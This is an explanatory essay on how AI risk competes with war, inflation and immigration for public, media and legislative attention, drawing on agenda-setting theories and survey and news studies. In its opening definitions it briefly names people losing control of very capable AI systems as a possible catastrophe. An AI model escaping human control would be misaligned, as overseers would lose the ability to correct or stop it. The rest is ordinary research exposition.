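# How War, the Economy and Immigration Compete with AI Risk for Public Attention

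## How public problems compete for limited attention

Public attention is scarce. A newspaper has limited pages, a legislature sits for a limited number of days, and a voter with a job and children may have half an hour a day for the news. Many more conditions could count as public problems than they can take up, so at any moment most get little notice, including some very serious ones. Sociologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied why a few problems get attention and the rest do not since at least the early 1970s. They call it crowding out when rising attention to one issue reduces attention to another.

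Artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same competition. People who want governments to guard against harm from AI need time from journalists, voters and legislators who also have wars, recessions and immigration disputes to deal with. AI risk is the harm that AI systems may cause, from present harms such as fraud with cloned voices to catastrophes such as people losing control of very capable systems. It is narrower than AI as an issue, which also includes data centres, power bills and jobs. Someone angry about a data centre being built next door is thinking about AI but may never have considered AI risk.

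### Agendas, salience and concern

Researchers call the set of problems a group is attending to its agenda. The media agenda consists of the issues that news outlets cover, the public agenda of the issues that citizens name as important, and the policy agenda of the issues on which governments act. The political scientist John Kingdon defined the policy agenda a little more broadly, as the subjects to which officials, and outsiders close to them, are paying "some serious attention at any given time". *The rise and fall of global health issues* applies his definition to global health. Researchers look for evidence of that attention in pledges, policy changes and budget commitments.

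The three agendas can differ widely. A murder trial can lead the news for weeks without any government acting on it, and bank regulators can spend years on capital rules that hardly any voters have heard of.

An issue's apparent place on the public agenda depends on how a survey asks about it. Salience is how readily people name an issue as important. The standard American measure is an open question from the polling company Gallup, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list of answers. Concern is how worried people say they are once the interviewer has named the issue. Large numbers of Americans tell pollsters that they worry a great deal about climate change, yet only a few in a hundred mention it when Gallup asks the open question. These results are consistent, because a respondent can worry about twenty things but has to choose among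 them when answering the open question. A campaigner who mistakes high concern for high salience will therefore overestimate the pressure on politicians to act.

### The public arenas model

The best-known account of how problems rise from obscurity to the top of these agendas is *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988). They treated public attention as a scarce resource and asked how people share it out. They defined a social problem, unusually, as a condition that people have labelled a problem "in the arenas of public discourse and action". By this definition, harmful pollution that nobody discusses is not yet a social problem. An issue can therefore enter or drop out of public discussion regardless of whether the situation has improved or worsened.

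Shaimaa and Bialous (2023), in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, draw a stronger claim from the model, that a problem's success in competing for attention has no substantial correlation with how many people it affects or how much harm it does. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since wars and economic depressions harm many people and rarely go unnoticed. The safer reading is that severity alone does not get a problem attention.

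An arena is a place where people discuss problems, choose among them and present them to others. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, gives Hilgartner and Bosk's list of arenas, which includes the executive and legislative branches of government, the courts, the news media, election campaigns, cinema, books, religious organisations, professional societies, the research community and private foundations. The people who promote problems, known in the model as operatives, compete with one another in these arenas. Some operatives are insiders, with ties to policymakers that let them press their case in private. Outsiders, such as protest movements, have to find supporters first and then compete for news coverage.

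Every arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can handle at one time. The limits differ from arena to arena. Onono, Rutherford and colleagues (2020) identified many of these limits for Kenyan health policy in *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya*, and the table combines their list with examples from Maratea and from Shaimaa and Bialous.

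| Arena or person | What runs short |
|---|---|
| Newspaper | Column inches |
| Television news | Minutes of airtime |
| Legislative committee | Hearing days, staff hours, budget, willingness to bear the political cost of acting |
| Private foundation | Discretionary income |
| Reporter | Time, budget, energy, standing with editors |
| Politician | Personal time, time before the next election, staff, media slots |
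| Member of the public | Time, money, "surplus compassion" |

The last entry in the table, surplus compassion, is Hilgartner and Bosk's phrase for the sympathy people have left for wider causes after dealing with their own immediate concerns. It is the hardest item in the table to measure, and it may be the most important for AI risk. Someone who has just lost a job, or whose rent has gone up by a fifth, has less of it left for a danger that may or may not arrive in five years. Hardship can therefore reduce the attention other problems get, even when no editor or politician has dropped them.

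These capacities can change. A broadcaster can lengthen a bulletin, and a parliament can set up another committee. The internet has removed most of the limits on space, but as Maratea points out, audiences have no more hours in the day than before.

Arenas lack room for every public problem, so people have to choose among them. The model holds that people in very different arenas choose on similar grounds, called the principles of selection. Writers who apply the model differ on how many principles there are, but five recur.

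The first principle is drama. Operatives have to present a problem vividly, with victims, villains or urgent danger, because a dry statement of the same facts does worse. The second is novelty. Editors and audiences stop responding to a claim they have heard many times, a problem known as saturation, so operatives must keep finding fresh angles on an old problem. Third, problems that touch on a society's existing cultural preoccupations find an audience more easily. The fourth principle is political bias, which gives an advantage to problems that powerful political or economic interests take up. The fifth is the routine of organisations. Newsrooms have deadlines and specialist desks, legislatures have sessions and election cycles, and a problem that fits these schedules gets attention when an equally serious one does not. In Shaimaa and Bialous's summary, all five principles have a stronger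 effect where capacity is small. A half-hour bulletin needs more drama than a monthly magazine, and its audience tires of a subject sooner.

People also compete over how to define a problem. Onono and colleagues interviewed 14 people who work on teenage reproductive health in Kenya and found several definitions of teenage pregnancy. Health officials treated it as something like a disease, to prevent and manage with contraception. Politicians saw it as a drain on national development. Religious and cultural circles saw it as a matter of weak morals, though some communities did not consider it a problem if the girl was married. The resulting policies conflicted. Kenya considered lowering the age of consent to 16 while still denying people of that age contraception. The researchers partly blame this disagreement for the issue's failure to gain a hold on the political agenda. People who worry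 about AI have a similar disagreement. Some are concerned about discrimination and fraud today, others about catastrophe later, and each camp has at times accused the other of using up the attention.

In the final step of the model, attention in one arena produces attention in others, which makes the results very unequal. A newspaper investigation prompts a committee to hold a hearing, and the hearing gives every other newspaper a story. A foundation notices the coverage and pays for research, which supplies material for the next hearing. Hilgartner and Bosk called these loops "engines" of growth. A problem that succeeds in one arena spreads quickly and may, in their words, "come to dominate not just one arena of public discourse but many". The loops turn a small lead into a large one, but they cannot run forever, because capacity is finite and each round of attention needs new drama to sustain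 it. *Junk News Bubbles* (Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the same lopsided pattern with a computer version of the model that included little more than a fixed total of attention, some random noise and a bonus for items already gaining attention.

Competition for attention produces a hierarchy of problems, which Geels and Penna (2015) summarise in three tiers. A few problems have "celebrity status". A larger number get some attention, mostly because professionals, activists and interest groups keep promoting them. Most are almost unknown outside a small circle. A problem in the middle tier can lose its place if its promoters stop their efforts or a larger problem comes along.

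### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Sixteen years before Hilgartner and Bosk, the economist Anthony Downs offered a simpler account in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Americans had suddenly become interested in the environment, much faster than the environment had changed, and Downs wanted to know how long the interest would last. He argued that most important domestic problems go through the same five stages, at varying speeds.

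1. Pre-problem. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Downs thought that conditions are usually worse at this point than later on, when people do take an interest. Racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States were his examples.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, make the public aware of the problem. Alarm comes together with confidence that the country can fix it soon, partly because voters press politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
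3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the trouble. Cars produce smog and traffic jams, and millions of people want to go on driving.
4. Decline. Some people are discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others are simply bored.
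5. Post-problem. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. It is still better off than before it was discovered, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of interest mostly survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created early in President Johnson's War on Poverty, was still running programmes after poverty had left the centre of debate, though with far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have taken.

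Downs thought only some problems follow this pattern. These problems tend to have three features: they hurt a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population, he estimated), they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. A problem that hurts most people directly should hold their attention for as long as it lasts.

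*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's cycle against changes in the organisation of the US federal government and found that activity came in waves, peaking during the height of public concern or immediately after it. This fits Downs's remark about surviving agencies, and it makes a short burst of attention more valuable than it looks, since governments build things during the burst that remain afterwards. But some problems don't move through the stages at all. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* reports that the identification of Rice's whale did not advance such a cycle in the news media, despite the animal's desperate situation. The same paper cites later researchers who think that broad subjects like climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely, rising and falling without reaching a final stage.

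The two theories differ mainly in why attention falls. Downs thinks an issue fades largely on its own, as people learn what a solution would cost and become discouraged or bored. Hilgartner and Bosk also allow for boredom, which they call saturation, but they add displacement by rival problems. In their account, the public might have stayed interested in a problem for another year if a more dramatic one had not displaced it. Downs mentions something similar only once, when he says that by the time an issue reaches the fourth stage, a newer and more compelling one is usually entering its second. He thinks the newer issue speeds up a decline that has already begun.

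The difference affects what AI risk campaigners should do. If Downs is right, attention will fall once people grasp what they would have to give up to slow or control AI, even when there is little other news, and campaigners should build institutions before that happens. If attention falls mainly because other issues displace AI risk, then attention lost to a war may return when the war ends, and it makes sense to keep experts, staff and draft bills ready for that moment. Both probably happen, but a graph of falling news coverage looks the same in either case.

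### AI risk under the principles of selection

Warnings about AI risk can be dramatic, but they have few dramatic events or pictures to support them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Few industries have described their own product in such terms. But the largest harms lie in the future, so there is no footage of them, and television producers have little to show except servers. Present harms are real but scattered and often invisible. If a scoring system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn that software made the decision. Maratea draws on the sociologist Sheldon Ungar to argue that claims about a problem do best when they are tied to a dramatic real event. Scientists' warnings about global warming, for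 instance, drew little notice until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988. A comparable AI event may be a long time coming, and many people who issue the warnings are trying to prevent one.

Novelty is AI risk's greatest advantage in the competition for attention. Developers release new systems every few weeks, and each one gives reporters a reason to return to the subject. But most of this news is about what the systems can do, what they cost or whose shares have risen. It counts as coverage of AI as an issue, and it can fill the space an editor has set aside for AI without mentioning AI risk. Saturation is another problem, because a warning that the danger is a few years off loses force when the audience hears it every year.

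Cultural preoccupations can both help and hinder public attention to AI risk. Stories about creations that escape their makers are at least as old as *Frankenstein*, and fear of machines taking people's work is older than the computer, so the basic idea needs no explanation. But the same familiarity lets people dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. Downs's observation about American optimism also applies here. A public that expects technology to solve problems may assume it will solve this one.

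AI risk has an unusual mix of political advantages and disadvantages. It has wealthy backers for such a new problem. Foundations fund research institutes and advocacy groups, and several of the people raising the alarm run large companies or have won major scientific prizes, so they can meet ministers without first organising public protests. But firms and investors with a great deal to lose from strict rules are on the other side, and some of the most vocal people warning about AI risk are also building the technology, which gives sceptics an easy reason to distrust them. In the United States, both major parties include people who worry about AI risk and people who dismiss it. This spares the issue some of the hostility that partisan causes attract, but it also means that neither party routinely campaigns on it.

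AI risk is at its greatest disadvantage in organisational routines. Newsrooms tend to give it to a technology reporter, so it reaches the front page only when an editor on another desk agrees that it is about politics or security. In legislatures it cuts across the responsibilities of many committees. The technical language makes it hard for a reporter or staff member with two hours to spare to check a claim about how a model behaves under testing. There is also no official monthly statistic on AI harm to prompt new stories. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* describes a related mechanism: institutions give priority to problems in categories they have publicly committed to addressing, as when a university's head deals first with whatever people on campus class as sexual harassment. Many organisations have such commitments on discrimination, privacy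 or workplace safety, but far fewer have one on AI catastrophe. The nearer harms of AI can therefore gain priority under existing commitments, while the catastrophic ones usually need somebody to establish a new one.

AI risk seems better able to gain public attention than to keep it. Novelty and striking claims from eminent people attract attention, but keeping it for years depends mostly on routine and a steady supply of events that nobody has to arrange. AI risk has little of either so far. Theory offers limited help in explaining how problems hold attention. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) complained that existing accounts of how social problems become public issues mostly describe the first brief burst of coverage and give much less attention to issues that stay in the news.

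### A war, a price rise and an immigration dispute

War does well on nearly every principle. It produces drama daily, and because each day's fighting differs from the last, it stays novel for some time. It touches old preoccupations with sacrifice and national honour. The government is a leading operative, and reporters feel obliged to attend its briefings. News organisations also have routines ready for covering war, which can lead them to report before they have judged the material. Maratea cites the observation that during the first Gulf War broadcasters passed on reports too fast for anyone to analyse them first. Castaldo and colleagues left shocks such as war out of their model because they thought the effect was obvious in every arena. Audiences do become saturated in a long war, especially in a country whose own soldiers are not dying.

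Price rises have almost no drama, but they hold attention because people notice them every week when they shop. Concern about them therefore doesn't depend on surplus compassion, and by making households poorer and more anxious, inflation may reduce the compassion they have left for other causes. Statistical offices publish the inflation rate on a fixed day each month, which guarantees news coverage, and the opposition party always has a reason to talk about it. Inflation also fails Downs's first test for a problem that fades, because it hurts the majority. People are unlikely to get bored of it while prices are still climbing.

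Disputes over immigration depend more on politics and culture than on daily experience. Many voters who care strongly about immigration seldom see its effects in person, but it raises the question of who belongs to the nation, and parties have built campaigns and careers on the answer. Border crossings, raids and court rulings regularly produce striking images, often because one side or the other has staged them. Attention can therefore rise while arrivals fall. Mismatches like this led Hilgartner and Bosk to their definition.

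AI risk depends much more on its promoters for public attention than war, the economy and immigration do. Soldiers, shopkeepers and border officials generate news about those issues in the ordinary course of their work. News about AI risk usually requires somebody to write a report, stage a demonstration or persuade a witness to testify.

### What the model cannot do

The model contains no quantities, so it does not specify how many problems a newspaper or a parliament can hold, how much drama makes up for a lack of political backing, or how long a problem can last before saturation sets in. Castaldo and colleagues found that nobody had turned it into mathematics in three decades, which they attributed to its complexity and lack of a formal description. Their own mathematical version models novelty but deliberately reduces drama, culture, politics and organisational routine to random noise,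 because they wanted to study the swings in attention that media produce by themselves. It therefore does not measure how much drama or political backing helps a problem gain attention. They called it a toy model and warned against fitting it to real data.

A more serious weakness is that the model can explain almost any outcome after the fact. If coverage of AI risk falls during a war, the model can attribute the fall to the war displacing it. If coverage rises, the model can attribute the rise to AI's novelty, to attention in one arena increasing attention in others, or to promoters connecting AI risk to the fighting. Similarly, saturation can explain why a tenth report on the same danger is ignored, and persistence can explain why it makes headlines. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that fits opposite outcomes equally well is of little use to campaigners or forecasters.

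The way researchers have used the model makes this worse. Onono and colleagues, like Shaimaa and Bialous, chose a problem they already believed was neglected and then used the principles to explain the neglect. Such studies are good at showing how people in different arenas talk past one another, but they cannot show that the principles cause success or failure, because they include no comparable problem that succeeded. Hilgartner and Bosk suggested empirical tests in their original article. For a fair test, researchers would have to state in advance which arena they are studying, how to measure its capacity and which problem should lose attention when another gains it.

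Whether the total amount of public attention is fixed is an open question. Onono and colleagues assume that it is, so any gain in visibility for one issue is a loss for another, and Castaldo and colleagues build the same assumption into their equations. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026), which followed the same users of the social network Bluesky through the outbreak of a geopolitical conflict, found that some topics lost attention to the conflict while others shared attention with it. Part of the apparent shift came from a change in who was posting.

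## Whether one issue's gain is another's loss

Researchers call an agenda zero-sum if its size is fixed, so that one issue can gain only what others lose. The classic studies of news and public opinion in the early 1970s implicitly built this idea into their method. They ranked a handful of issues by how much coverage each received and again by how many people thought each important, then compared the two lists. On a ranked list, an issue can move up only if another moves down. Later researchers used stronger statistics but usually followed one issue at a time, leaving out competing issues.

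*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) presents an equation for how issues draw public attention away from one another. Zhu, a communication researcher then at the University of Connecticut, tested it on American polls and news from the months around the 1991 Gulf War.

### The case for a fixed agenda

Zhu described public debate as a series of filters. Interest groups raise many issues, news outlets pick some of them, and audiences and politicians take in fewer still. In 1992, a network newscast ran for about 22 minutes excluding advertisements, enough for only 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Even interest groups, which had multiplied for two decades, had begun to compete for the same supporters.

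Zhu's argument depended mainly on the limits of the audience. He accepted that cable channels and specialist magazines had increased the volume of news, but he saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues it covered. He thought the public's agenda was even less likely to grow, because people tire when they have to pay attention to several things at once. When researchers let survey respondents name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

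### Recruitment and defection

Zhu's equation gives the change in an issue's salience from one week to the next:

ΔP = b × Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c × Σ(Nᵢ × P)

P is the share of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and M is the amount of news about it. Qᵢ and Nᵢ are the same measures for each rival issue i, and Σ means adding up the results for all the rivals. All values on the right side of the equation come from the week before.

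Zhu called the first half recruitment. News about the issue converts some of the people who are concerned about something else, and b measures how easily it does so. The second half is defection, in which news about rival issues wins over people concerned about this one, at a rate set by c. Each half multiplies coverage by audience because conversion needs both. News about the deficit cannot win people over from the war if nobody is concerned about the war, and people concerned about the war will not switch to the deficit if there is no news about it.

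The equation has no term for boredom, so an issue with no coverage keeps its supporters as long as its rivals get no coverage either. The equation is therefore a pure version of the displacement account, whereas Downs thought attention fades largely by itself.

In a preliminary test with an earlier form of the model, Zhu found that the usual one-issue method, which leaves out rival issues, had overstated the effect of an issue's own coverage by 30% to 78%.

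### One issue against all the others

The equation becomes easier to use if all the rivals are lumped together. Let M be the issue's share of all coverage, so that the rivals' share is 1 − M, and let P be its share of public salience, so that the rivals have 1 − P. Then:

ΔP = bM(1 − P) − c(1 − M)P

Salience stops changing when recruitment equals defection. Setting ΔP to zero and solving for P gives the resting point:

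P = bM / (bM + c(1 − M))

If b equals c, the denominator reduces to b and the resting point is M, so an issue with 5% of the coverage ends up with 5% of the salience. If news about the issue converts people less easily than news about its rivals, the issue ends up with a smaller share of salience than of coverage. The table shows both cases with illustrative numbers. The one-to-four ratio in the last column is an assumption.

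| Share of coverage | Salience if b = c | Salience if b is a quarter of c |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |

Suppose AI risk is in the last column, because a story about a possible future catastrophe changes fewer people's answers than a story about petrol prices does. With 5% of the coverage, its salience settles at about 1.3%. If a war then cuts its share of coverage to 3%, its salience falls to about 0.8%.

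That is a loss of two fifths, yet a poll would probably miss it. A typical Gallup survey interviews about 1,200 adults, so the number naming AI risk would drop from about 16 to about 9. Chance could easily produce that difference, and both months would show 1% because Gallup publishes whole percentages. An unchanged poll result is therefore weak evidence that a war has not drawn attention away from a small issue.

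For a small issue, the resting point is roughly M multiplied by b/c, so doubling the persuasiveness of the coverage raises it about as much as doubling the amount. During a war, editors may have no room for more stories about AI risk, and campaigners may do better to make the stories that still run more persuasive.

The model also implies a quick recovery. If b is 0.1 a week and c is 0.4 (again invented numbers), then in the first week after coverage drops to 3%, the issue gains 0.3% of the public and loses 0.5%, so its salience falls from 1.3% to about 1.1%. After four weeks it is at 0.84%, close to its new resting point. If coverage then returns to 5%, salience rises at almost the same speed. Real issues may not recover so neatly, since reporters may move to other subjects and campaign groups may run out of money while coverage is low.

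### The test of 1990 and 1991

Zhu tested the full equation on the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the economic recession, the three most salient issues of the time. Together they made up about 40% of answers to the most-important-problem question. He took 16 national polls from six polling operations between June 1990 and April 1991 and drew straight lines between their results to get a figure for each of 48 weeks. To measure coverage, he and his coders counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC.

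If the three issues compete as the theory requires, news about each should draw people away from the other two, so all six recruitment coefficients should be positive.

| News about | Recruits from people concerned about | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | 0.52 | Yes |
| War | Deficit | 0.47 | Yes |
| Recession | War | About 0.2 | No |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.045 | No |
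| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | Yes |
| War | Recession | −0.11 | Yes |

News about the deficit and news about the war each drew public attention away from the other issue at different times. War news did this after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as American-led forces built up in the Gulf and fighting looked certain. Around October, when a budget dispute shut down the federal government, people turned from the war to the deficit.

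By contrast, news about the deficit or the war slightly increased concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation was that reporters covering those two stories often speculated about the damage to the economy, which left part of the audience worried about a recession. Zhu called this "one-way attraction", and it is an early hint that a large issue can sometimes increase concern about another.

Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six coefficients had the predicted sign. But two of those four were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the remaining two coefficients were negative and significant, which contradicted the prediction. On a stricter reading, the study found clear mutual competition in one of the three possible pairs.

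The small number of polls is a further weakness. With 16 polls in 48 weeks, at least two thirds of the weekly figures are estimates, filled in along a straight line between polls. If concern about the war was 10% in one poll and 25% in the next, three weeks later, the weeks between would be filled in as 15% and 20%. If an event in the final week caused the whole rise, these figures would show opinion moving two weeks before its cause. This undermines the claim that news came first and opinion followed. The estimates also add no information, so the results look more precise than they are.

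Events could also have affected both news coverage and public opinion directly. A government shutdown puts the deficit on the front page, but it also closes offices and stops pay, which people notice without reading a newspaper. In the model, the whole change in opinion counts as an effect of coverage.

Zhu acknowledged two other problems. The model assumed that people moved only among the three issues, but more than half of all answers were about something else. It also used totals, which cannot show how any one person's answer changed. If concern about the deficit falls by ten points while concern about the war rises by ten, the same people may have switched from one to the other. Or people worried about the deficit may have switched to crime, while people worried about drugs switched to the war.

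### Six decades of the public agenda

In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) studied a longer period than those ten months, using Gallup's most-important-problem polls from 1958 to 2020. They allowed for issues to compete, rise together or have no effect on each other. They found that the American agenda was "essentially competitive" and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the period, even as cable television, the internet and social media arrived.

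Issues about material security, such as prices or physical safety, were more likely to compete with one another, while issues about what political scientists call postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and the quality of life, were more likely to rise together. War and inflation are material issues. AI risk could be either kind, depending on whether people think of it as a threat to their jobs and safety or as a question about what sort of society they want.

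Issues could still compete for attention while the agenda grew, so researchers have also tried to measure the agenda's size. They distinguish capacity, the number of issues on the agenda at one time; diversity, how evenly attention is spread across them; and turnover, how quickly issues come and go. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political Agenda* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) combines the first two in a single number, the effective number of issues. Five issues with 20% of attention each count as five. If one of them takes 60% and the other four keep 10% each, the effective number falls to about 3.4. By this measure, a war that draws attention from other issues can shrink the agenda considerably even if every issue stays on it.

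In a 1995 paper, Maxwell McCombs and Zhu measured all three properties in Gallup data from 1954 to 1994. They found that diversity had risen and that issues were moving on and off the agenda faster. Wagner (2023), in *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity*, extended the diversity series to 2020 and found it still generally rising. About 28% of Americans named the leading problem in 1972, defence, while under 16% named the leading problem in 2019, the working of government. But Camargo and colleagues report that later researchers who repeated the turnover analysis found little change over the years. Those researchers also doubted the method, which came from medical research on how long patients survive, because an issue that drops off the agenda can come back.

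Rising diversity may mean only that the public spreads the same amount of attention over more issues, not that it pays more attention in total. McCombs and Zhu attributed the rise in diversity to education, reasoning that better-educated people take an interest in a wider range of problems. Others point to the growing number of news sources.

Gallup's current figures give a rough check on the total. Interviewers ask for the most important problem but accept more than one answer, so the percentages add up to more than 100. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the monthly totals from March to September 2026 stayed between 133% and 137%, as if about one respondent in three had named a second problem. Gallup (2026) gives totals of 140% for January and 135% for February. The United States went to war with Iran during these months, and the total should have risen if people had simply added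 the war to their existing answers, but it did not. Between February and May, the share naming an economic problem rose from 25% to 37%, while the share naming any other kind fell from 78% to 69%.

This is good evidence that answers replace one another, but weaker evidence that people's concerns do, because a question about "the most important problem" invites one answer, and few people will offer three. Respondents in the studies that Zhu cited named more problems when researchers encouraged them to. A stable total number of answers may reflect the question's unchanged wording as much as any limit on attention.

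*Consensus without focus* (Meirick and Edy, 2019) argues that news coverage can make people share concerns about problems outside their own experience, and so broaden the range of issues the public cares about. Most people will learn about AI risk through news coverage, if they learn about it at all. If the paper is right, an extra story about AI risk need not take attention away from another issue, at least when no crisis is filling the news.

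### Shares that must add up to 100

A simpler objection to nearly all this research is that shares of a fixed total must add up to 100%. If one issue's share rises, at least one other must fall, so the figures will show competition even if nobody has lost interest in any issue.

If the public had 100 units of worry, with 10 for the deficit, 10 for a war and 80 for everything else, the deficit's share would be 10%. If the war then escalated and worry about it tripled to 30 units, while other worries stayed the same, the total would rise to 120 and the deficit's share would fall to 8.3%. A researcher looking at the shares would conclude that the war had taken attention from the deficit, although nobody had become less worried about the deficit.

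If the issues' shares vary equally and every pair is equally correlated, this effect makes the correlation between any two issues −1 divided by one less than the number of issues. With three issues it is −0.5, and with eleven it is −0.1. A correlation of −0.3 between two issues out of three therefore indicates less competition than arithmetic alone would produce.

This problem affects some studies more than others. Zhu's three issues made up only 40% of answers, so the deficit and the war could both have risen at the expense of other issues rather than each other. The problem is more serious for Peng and Zhu's finding that the agenda is mainly competitive, because their data cover the whole agenda. Their contrast between material and postmaterialist issues is harder to explain by arithmetic alone, though arithmetic may contribute to it, because war and the economy have the biggest swings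 and other issues have to offset them.

Statisticians deal with the problem by analysing ratios between shares. In the example above, the ratio of the deficit to everything else is 10 to 80 both before and after the war escalates, which shows that the war did not draw attention from the deficit in particular. If people worried about the deficit had switched to the war and no one else had, the ratio would have fallen. In *Look Over There. Where?*, Jokinsky, Lipsmeyer and colleagues apply models designed for shares of a whole to Americans' answers about the most important problem, and find that different groups within the public shift in parallel after economic and international shocks. An issue is therefore unlikely to escape the effects of a war just because its supporters are concentrated in one such group.

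In some settings the arithmetic itself matters. A front page with room for eight stories must drop one to add another, even if the editor thinks no less of the dropped story. An open survey question works similarly when respondents give a single answer. So the objection does little to weaken the claim that one issue can reduce another's salience, which is what politicians tend to see. Showing that people worry less about AI risk because they worry more about a war would require measuring concern about each issue separately.

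### More outlets and the same number of hours

If issues compete because media space is limited, the internet should have eased the competition. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, distinguish three limits: how much journalists can produce, how much outlets can carry, and how much audiences can take in. Digital media loosen the first two limits.

Blogs were an early test of whether new media space eases the competition between issues. They added a lot of space, but most of them drew few readers. According to figures Maratea collected, the number of blogs grew from about 50 in 1999 to between 2.4 million and 4.1 million in 2004. Nearly nine in ten got fewer than 100 visits a day, while the political blog Daily Kos got more than half a million.

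Jang and Park tested this more directly by studying discussion of a ferry disaster. In April 2014 the *Sewol* capsized off South Korea, killing more than 300 people, most of them teenagers on a school trip. The public blamed President Park Geun-hye's government for a botched rescue. Attention then also turned to the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, who went on the run and was later found dead. Many Koreans suspected the government of using Yu as a scapegoat. For 122 days the researchers tracked how much of the discussion of the ferry mentioned the government and how much mentioned Yu.

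More attention to Yu went with less attention to the government in every source studied. Across online news, the standardised coefficient was −0.29, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in attention to Yu accompanied a fall of 0.29 standard deviations in attention to the government. The coefficient was −0.28 and −0.37 in two conservative newspapers and −0.42 and −0.38 in two liberal ones. The liberal papers had no reason to protect the president, so political loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. The coefficient was −0.36 on Twitter, which has no front page to fill, and −0.25 on blogs.

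The Twitter result suggests that the limit is in the audience, but Twitter users may instead have been following newsrooms that had their own limits. Past news coverage of Yu helped to predict how much people tweeted about him, while tweets did not predict the coverage. For the government, neither medium predicted the other. The study also concerns two targets of blame within one story, a narrower question than whether a ferry disaster pushes the economy out of the news.

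Other work on social media suggests that issues both compete and cooperate. According to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from the Hong Kong research centre that Zhu directs, he and a group of computer scientists reproduced issue competition on social media in 2013 and added cooperation between issues to their account the next year. The Bluesky study of 2026 also found both competition and cooperation.

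The internet may have changed which issues each person follows more than how much attention people pay in total. In a February 2021 experiment with 433 people, Wagner let some participants choose their news and assigned the others theirs. Those who chose had more diverse agendas, even though the pandemic was drawing public attention to a single issue. Wagner gives the example of a businessperson who follows economic policy. During the Vietnam War, such a viewer had to sit through the war report to reach the business news. Today, someone like that can read about tax all day and largely avoid the war in Ukraine.

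People who already follow AI risk can keep reading about it during a war, so a war probably draws few of them away. It is more likely to reduce the casual audience, who come across AI risk mainly on general news programmes or at the top of popular websites, where space and airtime are still limited and a war takes up much of both.

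## What past wars, recessions and a pandemic did to other issues

Researchers have tested crowding out most thoroughly on climate change. Some measured attention by counting news stories, social media posts or answers to Gallup's open question. Others measured concern by asking survey respondents how worried they were about climate change. During COVID-19, attention to climate change fell by roughly half or more in Switzerland, Britain and the United States, but concern barely moved in studies that questioned the same people before and during the pandemic.

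### Crises and the news

The media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre studied 30 years of Swedish television news and found that reports on the economy and on armed conflict crowded out environmental news in times of crisis. In *Obstacle or Opportunity for the Environment*, Biancalana and Loreti (2024) summarise her explanation, which is that many environmental problems struggle to get into the news because they are long-term, complex and uncertain. Researchers call such problems unobtrusive, because most people do not run into them in daily life. However, a surge of interest in one environmental problem brought more coverage of the others on Sweden's main public news programme between 1961 and 2010.

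Environmental news can fall during a war without the war being the cause, for example because ministers stopped making environmental announcements or campaigners went quiet. To isolate the effect of a rival story, researchers need one whose timing is unrelated to the issue that loses coverage. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) used the Olympic Games.

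The two economists checked whether American network news covered each of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent help. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, and the office responded to 19%. Two storms in India illustrate the effect they were looking for. One killed 250 people around spring 1998, when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, the step that releases the office's aid. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government.

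The Olympics help test whether news coverage brings disaster relief, because their dates are set years in advance and they don't affect how severe a disaster is. Comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would not be enough, since severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, and officials who already plan to help may tip off reporters. Eisensee and Strömberg also allowed for differences between countries, types of disaster, months and years. If disasters during the games still get less coverage and less relief than similar disasters at other times, the games are the likely reason.

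A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These effects are large, given how few disasters made the news or received relief at all. The economists also measured how crowded the news was at other times by timing the top three items in each evening's bulletins. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in October 1995, those items took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme. When the top three items ran 2.4 minutes longer on average over the 40 days after a disaster, the disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 points and its chance of relief by 3.

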